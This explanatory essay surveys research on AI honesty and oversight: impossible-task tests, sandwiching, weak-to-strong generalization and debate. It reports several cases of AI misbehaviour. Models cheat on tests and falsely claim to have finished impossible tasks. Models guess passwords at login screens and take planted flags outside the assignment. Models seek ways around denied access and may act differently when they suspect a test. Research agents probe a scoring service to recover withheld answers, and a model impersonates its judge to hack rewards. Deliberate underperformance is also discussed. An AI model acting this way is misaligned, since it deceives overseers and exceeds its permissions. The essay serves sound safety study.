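The second column helps answer the question about competence. Adding a sentence to the prompt reduced Opus 4.7's cheating from 45 to 12.5 per cent without making the tasks any easier. In roughly a third of the attempts without that sentence, then, the model apparently could have refrained from cheating but didn't. A user who asks for working code presumably doesn't want the tests subverted, with or without the extra sentence. This argument is close to the original Codex one, but improves on it because the researchers measured how the model responded to the instruction.

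The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. All the figures are multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. If so, a rate of 45 per cent would be uncertain by about 15 points in either direction, and Mythos Preview would not be clearly better than the others. The drop for Opus 4.7 would still be too large to attribute to chance. But a prompt against cheating does not always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0 per cent of attempts with the ordinary prompt and 31.6 per cent with the prompt against cheating.

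In 29 per cent of attempts, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished an impossible programming task set by Apollo. The rates for earlier models were lower, at 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. Bowkis and colleagues cite the 29 per cent alongside the 45 per cent of attempts in which Opus 4.7 tried to cheat, as extreme cases of behaviour that appears to get worse as tasks get harder. The two rates are not comparable, because a model could cheat and then admit it, or write honest code that fails and claim that it works. Apollo found no deception by GPT-5.5 on its other tests of whether a model hides important information, which suggests that the problem was fairly specific to tasks the model could not complete.

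A model can also pass a test made only of impossible tasks by giving up on everything. To catch this, a tester could mix in solvable tasks that look equally hard and combine the two error rates in the same way as Youden's J:

J = 1 − (share of impossible tasks it claims to have done) − (share of solvable tasks it declares impossible)

A model that always gives up scores 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, the same as one that always claims success. If GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on 29 per cent of impossible tasks and wrongly gave up on, say, 10 per cent of solvable ones, its J would be 0.61. The published rates for impossible tasks give only the first of these numbers.

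The same method could work for mathematics that nobody can follow. A tester could ask for a proof of a statement known to be false, perhaps a true theorem changed slightly so that it has a counterexample. Any proof the model returns is wrong, and the tester knows this without reading it, however long it is. The tester has to know that the statement is false, but checking a counterexample is often much easier than checking a proof. The test measures the model's tendency to bluff, but it cannot show whether the model's proof of some other statement is correct.

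### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released in September, describes a different kind of impossible task. The model had to do some work on a computer but reached a login screen for which it had no password. It could have reported the problem, but every Claude model that Anthropic tested tried to obtain login details every time, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20 per cent of attempts.

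Anthropic traced the habit to its own training. A small share of the training tasks had opened on a login screen but gave no password, and the model could sometimes finish and earn the reward by guessing a common one such as "admin123". If a grader rewards only finished tasks, an honest report that the task is impossible earns the same as any other failure, while a lucky guess earns the full reward. The model then began guessing on computer tasks where guessing had never been rewarded. After an audit, Anthropic set aside about half of its computer-use training environments because they encouraged cheating or made it possible.

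Such behaviour is much rarer on ordinary tasks. Anthropic looked for clear contradictions between what a model did during training and what it reported. On a shared set of tasks, it found them in 0.18 per cent of Mythos 5.1's attempts and 0.59 per cent of Opus 4.6's. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss a problem that appears mainly when a task can't be done. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated audit.

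OpenAI reports a large improvement for GPT-6 Astra, also released in September 2026. Its researchers took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. They planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach but clearly outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously tried to take the planted flag 55.4 per cent of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 per cent of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 48 per cent for Sol, perhaps because the effort level was different.

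Astra also did better than Sol on other tests in the OpenAI system card, though its advantage was not always as complete. When the search tool they needed was broken, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. In another test, the model received a warning or was denied access partway through a job. Sol looked for a way around this in 64 per cent of attempts and Astra in 19 per cent. Chen and colleagues had expected the misalignment they found to persist or get worse as models grew. The increase in false reports from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is consistent with that, but Astra's results suggest that training can reverse the trend, at least for behaviour that developers test for.

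OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the planted-flag test, although its training does penalise cheating on other tasks. It also warns that the test covered only two planted targets, so a rate of zero is limited evidence about other situations. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic argues that OpenAI may have suppressed particular bad behaviours one at a time and left their cause in place. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but the critic points out that minor flags were almost as common for both models. This fits the critic's explanation, but many of the minor flags could also have been false alarms, whose number would hardly change however much the model improved. The critic has stronger evidence from outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who saw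 Astra take malicious actions in up to 12 per cent of simulated runs in which it was unclear whether the model was allowed to use the internet.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work. This is a particular concern with impossible tasks, because contradictory requirements can look like a deliberate test, although real users write them too. Apollo found signs that GPT-5.5 suspected a test of its alignment in 22.1 per cent of samples, compared with 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned such suspicions far less often than GPT-5.5. It may have noticed fewer tests, or noticed them without writing that down.

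A model that doesn't recognise the test may still behave differently on work that is very hard but possible. A model loses little by admitting that two tests contradict each other, because nobody could have satisfied both. It has more reason to pass off a proof with one missing step as complete, since the proof might be right and the reader may never find the gap. Researchers could check whether models that bluff on impossible tasks also bluff on hard ones, but they would need to know the right answers to the hard ones.

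## Supervision tested where the answer is known but withheld

Researchers can test a supervisor on questions that the supervisor can't answer but someone else can, withholding the answers until the supervisor has finished. The supervisor is then in much the same position as someone judging a proof they cannot follow, except that the researchers can check the verdict afterwards, which they couldn't do if nobody knew the answer.

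In these tests, either people supervise a model that knows more about the subject than they do, or a small model takes their place and supervises a larger one.

### Non-experts in charge of a better-informed model

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed the version with people and called it sandwiching. The starting point was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. It seemed able to give better advice than it did, but the people asking often knew too little medicine to get that advice from it.

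In a sandwiching experiment, a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group supervises the model, and the experts set the standard for the result. For example, people who cannot program would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who speak English but hardly any French would try to train a translation model. The supervisors could ask a model to explain technical terms, split a problem among many people, or use any other form of scalable oversight, which means methods that help people supervise work they could not evaluate unaided. Cotra wants the training to use no data from the experts. Otherwise a developer could get a model to give good medical advice by fine-tuning it on examples of such advice, which would not show how to supervise a model when no such examples exist.

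*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified experiment of this kind, run at Anthropic. Its definition of misalignment resembles the Codex paper's. A system is misaligned on a task if it does the task poorly when simply asked, but would do it well after a modest intervention such as some fine-tuning.

The experiment used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from school to professional level. QuALITY is the reading test also used in the study of misled raters. Here, participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. For both sets, participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model before choosing an answer and stating their confidence. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

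| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individual participants closed about 55 per cent of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' score on MMLU, and about 63 per cent on QuALITY. The MMLU expert score is a guess at what a committee of specialists would get. Bowman and colleagues take the assisted participants' improvement over the model alone as initial evidence that the model was somewhat misaligned, since people could get better answers out of it than it gave when asked directly. That seems only partly right, because the participants also did some of the reasoning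 themselves and caught the model's arithmetic mistakes.

The participants used simple methods. They asked the model for facts and definitions before asking the question itself. They also asked about each option in a separate conversation to expose inconsistencies in its answers. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it. This last method works well because they could check a quotation in seconds, but had no time to judge the answer without one.

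The participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54 per cent to 80 per cent. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81 per cent of those answers were correct. A supervisor without an answer key would have to rely on that confidence and would be wrong on nearly one in five of these answers. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

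The experiment was small, with five people working on each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group; these two had scored 84 and 89 per cent without help, so they hardly counted as non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves. But showing the answers removed one of the hardest parts of the real problem, deciding without an answer key when a method is reliable enough to trust. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend their method for high-stakes decisions.

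### Questions that a web search does not settle

A time limit makes people unqualified only artificially. For GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Rein and colleagues looked for questions that capable people get wrong because they don't know the subject. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the main figures. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely, but got only 34 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after an adjustment for flaws they recognised in hindsight. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent when the test came out, slightly above the people from outside the field.

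These questions are a harder test of supervision than the timed stories. With the stories, a participant can ask the model for a quotation and look it up, but most people evidently can't tell whether an argument in quantum chemistry is right, even after half an hour of searching.

The experts' score is also a weak standard, because they got a third of the questions wrong. The organisers therefore made GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Requiring two experts to reach the official answer tends to remove questions with wrong answer keys, whereas the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam collected them. Models have improved substantially on GPQA since GPT-4. Once a model outscores the experts, researchers can still use the answer key to check whether non-experts supervise it well, but they can no longer use expert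 supervision as an upper limit for comparison.

### Asking for software without knowing how to specify it

A commenter on Cotra's post compares the problem to a business owner who needs a contract from a lawyer. The lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants, and the owner knows roughly what they want but not the law. The commenter says that an owner who was also a lawyer would usually get a better contract, and that centuries of practice have not produced a good general solution. The commenter also expects projects that depend on human feedback to produce work that only looks good. Cotra agrees that this is a major danger but thinks attempts at sandwiching could lead to the ideas needed to avoid it.

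In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied the software version of the contract problem. They collected details of real websites and had AI models turn them into requirements documents, which list what a site should do. Each document stood for a user's hidden wishes. The user began with a vague request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system then divided the job into a tree of small topics and asked the user easy questions about each. The user could choose an option, rank several, or answer "don't care" or "don't know". Later questions depended on these answers, and finally a model wrote its own requirements document. The alignment score was the share of the hidden requirements that this document met.

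| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 54 per cent is for Gemini. It compares 0.554 with 0.359 for free conversation, which did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the gain was 19 per cent for Gemini, 39 per cent for GPT-5 and less than 4 per cent for Claude.

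The "users" in this table were also a language model, DeepSeek-R1, playing a non-expert, and another model played the expert judge. The researchers hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases, and the score again rose as that person answered more questions. The simulated user had the complete list of wishes, so it could always recognise the right option, whereas real users often discover what they want only when they see the wrong thing.

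This score comes closer than the definitions considered so far to measuring whether users got what they wanted. But it covers only the specification, and a user who has agreed to a good requirements document still can't tell whether 20,000 lines of code fulfil it. Scalable oversight also remains mostly a research topic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

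### A weak model as the teacher

Experiments with people are slow, and every new method needs new participants. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) therefore used a small model in place of people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score, which they call the ceiling, measures how well the larger model can do with perfect supervision.

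The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the weak model to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent. Then PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches the weak model, and 1 if it matches the ceiling model, which was trained on the correct labels.

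PGR measures how much of a model's ability the supervision brings out, not how good the model's work is. In one experiment, an old image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy taught two newer vision models. One reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, for a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of 0.42. The second student was more accurate, but the supervision brought out a smaller share of its ability.

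Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student model might beat the teacher whose labels it learns to reproduce, because a large model has already learned many tasks in its earlier training. The teacher then only has to indicate which task to do, and even poor labels may be enough for that. They tested the idea on models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
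| 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics and sentiment | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Above 0.4 across small gaps, close to 0 with the smallest teachers | A chain of models, each teaching a somewhat larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, rarely above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

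On the language tasks, the confidence reward raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but it made small students slightly worse. None of the remedies worked well on all three kinds of task. For example, the chain of models helped in chess but had no effect on the preference task.

The poor result on preferences matters most for alignment, because RLHF depends on predicting them. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people. Extra training on the conversations raised PGR for preferences by 0.1 to 0.2. But they didn't train a language model against the resulting reward models, so they don't know whether the improvement would last once a model began to exploit the remaining errors.

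A supervisor might avoid errors by labelling only problems that are easy enough to judge. Burns and colleagues tried this in chess by training models on easy puzzles with the correct moves. The models improved on average but did no better than before on the hardest puzzles. On some language tasks, large models trained on easy examples did well on the rest. Training on correct labels for easy problems can therefore help with harder ones, but not reliably.

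### When a student can improve on its teacher

The student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it, since copying every answer would give it the teacher's accuracy and a PGR of 0. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes how Charikar and colleagues made this precise for tasks where the model predicts a number and error is measured as squared distance. They treat training on weak labels as finding the prediction closest to the teacher's from those the student can represent.

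This has a simple geometrical picture. Imagine the student's possible predictions as a flat sheet that includes the truth, with the teacher as a point above the sheet. Training moves the student to the point directly below the teacher. The teacher, the student and the truth then form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras's theorem

(student's error)² = (teacher's error)² − (disagreement)²

If the teacher is 5 units from the truth and 3 units from the student, the student is 4 units from the truth. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to another measure of error, again under certain assumptions. The student does better than the teacher because it cannot copy the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher's point also lies on the sheet, the student can copy it perfectly, so the disagreement is zero and the student is no more accurate than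 the teacher.

Burns and colleagues found the same thing in experiments with artificial labels. The student did much better than its labels when their errors were random. When the researchers built the student so that it could reproduce everything the teacher did, it hardly improved on the teacher, although the labels were just as accurate as those with random errors. In a more extreme test, they added the weak model's verdict to the text of every question, so that the student could copy it directly. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence reward.

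The analogy with human supervisors has a serious weakness. Future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably predict people's judgements well, including the mistaken ones. In the experiments, though, larger students copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising and warn that it may make their results too optimistic. One check they suggest is to have eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models and see whether the pattern holds.

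They also worry that the tasks were easier for their students because the training text already contained examples of people doing them well. The image experiment partly addresses this worry, because the newer vision models had learned from unlabelled pictures but still outperformed their teacher.

Too much training also causes the student to copy its teacher. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the labels. Stopping at the peak would have added about 0.15 to PGR on the language tasks and 0.05 on the preference task, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find it. The 2025 theory paper recommends limited training too, along with a well-calibrated teacher, one whose confidence matches its accuracy. The people who were 99 per cent confident and 81 per cent correct would not meet that condition.

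### AI agents that optimise PGR

In 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to look for ways to raise PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents propose methods, run experiments and share their findings. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

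Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents could invent new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so their best score overstates how good the method is.

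One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the teacher's false positive and false negative rates separately for different kinds of example. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that people prefer answer A, and the teacher, which is right 60 per cent of the time on such examples, says B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that people prefer A becomes

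(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

So the student would still learn A. If the teacher were only guessing, the probability would stay at 0.8 and the student would learn entirely from its own estimate.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relies even less on the teacher. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern with the properties of a preference, such as reversing when the two answers swap places. The search doesn't reveal which end of the pattern means "better", so the method picks the end that matches most of the teacher's labels. It also gives less weight to examples where the pattern and the teacher's label differ. A rough indication of what people want may therefore be enough, provided the student can already tell better answers from worse ones fairly well.

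The methods transferred to other tasks only when that condition held. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's unaided judgement was much weaker. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect, plausibly, that asking for a one-letter answer without any reasoning didn't draw out the larger model's judgement properly, but they didn't test this. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents of this kind had also improved a model's scores on safety benchmarks, and that the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, so transfer is possible.

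The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In programming, they ran the code, so they didn't need the teacher or the student. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers, but an agent could recover some of them by changing one prediction at a time and checking with the scoring service whether PGR went up. On a test of 1,000 questions with a gap of 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, one more correct answer raises PGR by 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. Agents used this method on the five examples they were least sure of.

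Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Each score is computed from the withheld answers, so an agent that sees it can learn something about them. The transfer tests are therefore more informative than the 0.97, because the agents developed their methods without repeatedly checking them against the new tasks.

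### From a good score to an aligned model

Sandwiching and PGR both need someone who knows the answers, so neither can measure how well supervision works on a proof that no mathematician can judge. Cotra argues that a method that works across several fields and levels of supervisor skill should keep working when models become slightly better than the best people. This is a reasonable hope for a small step, but some evidence counts against it. In chess, PGR fell as the student model got larger and the teacher stayed the same. AI judges also tend to miss more of the errors in a stronger model's work.

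Cotra also suggests checks that don't need an expert who is better than the model. Researchers could give the same assistance to ordinary people and to experts, and see whether the two groups train models that behave alike. If they do, the assistance may have made up for the missing expertise. But if both groups depend on the same AI assistant, it could mislead them in the same way. Researchers could also wait for outcomes, such as how a model's stock picks have performed after a year. Waiting is less useful for checking a proof. Cotra also doesn't want to depend on outcomes for long, because a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the instruments that measure them.

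A deceptive model can also have a high PGR. A student that gives the right answers whenever someone might be able to check will score close to 1, but it could still deceive people on questions that nobody can check. The score is also misleading if the model deliberately underperforms when researchers measure the ceiling. In the earlier example, if the model could have reached 90 per cent but showed only 80, its PGR would appear to be 0.6 when the true figure was (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.4.

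A student that reproduces its teacher's labels has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, even though it has done what it was trained to do. Whether this is a fault depends on what the labels express. People who approve a wrong proof because they missed a gap would want the model to correct them, but people who prefer short answers would want it to comply. PGR counts any departure from the answer key as an error, so someone has to decide beforehand which of the supervisor's judgements are mistakes and which are preferences.

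PGR is better understood as a measure of supervision than of a model's alignment, and Burns and colleagues don't present it as a test of intentions. They plan to start with a model that has learned only to predict text and draw out its judgements, such as whether a statement is true or a program has a security hole. Developers could then use those judgements to train another model. Burns and colleagues assume that the first model has no long-term goals and isn't already deceiving its developers, but they say this still needs testing. Cotra is very uncertain whether sandwiching would help against a model that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly, but expects milder cases to appear first, in models that can do less harm.

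Experimenters can study skilful deception before a model that deceives people unprompted appears. Bowman and colleagues point out that in a debate, where a model argues for each side of a question, it has to make the best case it can for a wrong answer. Non-experts then face skilful deception even if the model is normally honest, and experimenters can compare their judgments with the withheld answer to measure how often the deception succeeds.

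## Debate: a judge who checks one disputed step

A judge who can't follow a long calculation may still be able to check one line of it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game for finding the line to check. Two equally capable models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most useful true information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers train both models on these verdicts and can afterwards ask for an answer without holding a debate.

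In debate, an answer counts as good if it survives the strongest objection that an equally capable opponent can raise before a judge of limited ability. The judge has to settle only the final disputed point, but the opponent has to be able to find it. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting.

The judge also has to wait for the debate to finish before deciding. "AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller judging a debate about where to go on holiday. Bali looks better than Alaska until one model says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. That seems decisive until the other model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

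### From a long calculation to one number

Irving and colleagues show how a debate could settle how many primes a huge range contains. For a small example, take the range from 0 to 15, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one model, the proposer, gives a total of seven. It must divide that total between the two halves of the range, and the opponent picks the half it disputes.

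| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Proposer's split | Opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 for 8, 1 for 9 | 9 |

The judge can see that 9 is 3 × 3, so the proposer loses. The judge only had to add a few small numbers and test one number. A wrong total can't come from two correct halves, so the opponent always has a false claim to pursue. If the total had been right, the proposer could have given correct figures throughout, and the opponent would have had nothing to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one row to the table, so a range of about a trillion numbers needs 40 splits.

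A debate about a program can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one model that submits a large change to some software and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coding model defends the function by tracing its steps on that input. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the software runs on a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

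If the proposer writes out a whole computation in advance, the judge needs to read very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated that the judge reads log₂ s + 3 binary digits for a computation of s elementary operations, each with two inputs. The opponent names the operation it disputes, and the judge reads the number that identifies it, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a million operations, the total is about 23 digits.

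### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how much debate could expand the range of problems a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If it only has to check a proposed solution, it can handle the class NP, which includes problems whose solutions seem very hard to find but are easy to check.

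In a debate about a question q, the proposer can be sure of winning if

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

where the proposer makes statements x₁, x₃ and so on, and the opponent makes the others. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debates of this form cover every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move is the best one, but can count the score after two perfect players have finished the game.

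The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. Perfect play could require an astronomical amount of computation. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the opponent must know the true count for each half to dispute the right one. The theorem also doesn't show that training would produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. In their own, much more modest experiment, two agents competed to convince a simple classifier of what a handwritten digit was by revealing pixels to it. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

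### Is checking easier than producing?

Debate builds on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it, which is also why Leike expects human feedback to work on many tasks. The idea clearly holds for factorisation, since finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be infeasible, but a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second. It also holds for a formal proof, which may take years to find but which Lean can check step by step.

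It is more doubtful that a judge can check a large code base. A judge can confirm a bug quickly by running the program on an input that makes it fail, but no single input shows that there are no bugs. Debate might help because the judge only has to decide whether the program fails on the input the opponent names, though someone still has to find that input.

Research judgements are harder still. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a social-science project, which might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then report the most surprising one. Even an expert reading the finished paper might see nothing wrong.

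Irving and colleagues accept that a flaw may be too subtle for a judge to find. They would have a second model point it out and, if that objection is also hard to judge, let the first model point out a flaw in the objection. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who tested debate with people in 2020, are more doubtful. In *Debate update*, they argue that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of many conclusions even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson can check. An expert's confidence may come from experience with similar cases, and turning that experience into explicit steps can make the argument enormously long.

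The optimists seem right about claims that a single counterexample can refute, provided a debater can find it. Barnes and Christiano's objection applies more to conclusions that depend on a lot of background knowledge.

### Debates before weaker judges

The most encouraging early experiment gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used two-answer questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo could read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't see the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which the judge can question a single model that argues for an assigned answer. That answer was wrong half of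 the time.

| Help given to the judge | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This suggests that an opponent can prevent some of the harm from rewarding persuasive answers.

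The verified quotations may explain much of debate's benefit. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but it gave little or no advantage on mathematics, logic and other tasks without hidden information.

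When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, judges believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were much better at noticing when it had chosen the wrong answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The researchers tested five pairings of models and measured how well the judge recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. In three pairings, the critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy with the main prompts. It made no clear difference in the other two.

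In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while its false negative rate hardly changed, so J rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge did less of its own checking after receiving a critique. The gap between the critic's ability to check solutions and its ability to produce them did not predict whether debate would help, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough when the judge only has to assess a finished answer.

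People may benefit from debate where weaker AI judges do not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference. A weighted vote combining several people's post-debate answers was 65.3 per cent accurate. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall could be due to chance.

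### Training models with debate

These experiments mostly test judges, but the original proposal was to train the debaters on the judges' verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that such training raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points on debates about a hidden text. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training with less compute by generating many arguments and selecting the most successful. Adding a critic made the proposer's answers more accurate, but optimising the critic as well brought little further improvement.

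Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the debate version, the model being trained sometimes wrote solutions and sometimes criticised them. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the criticism 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

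Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 without one and 77.3 when the model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the last two.

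The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. That is probably more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

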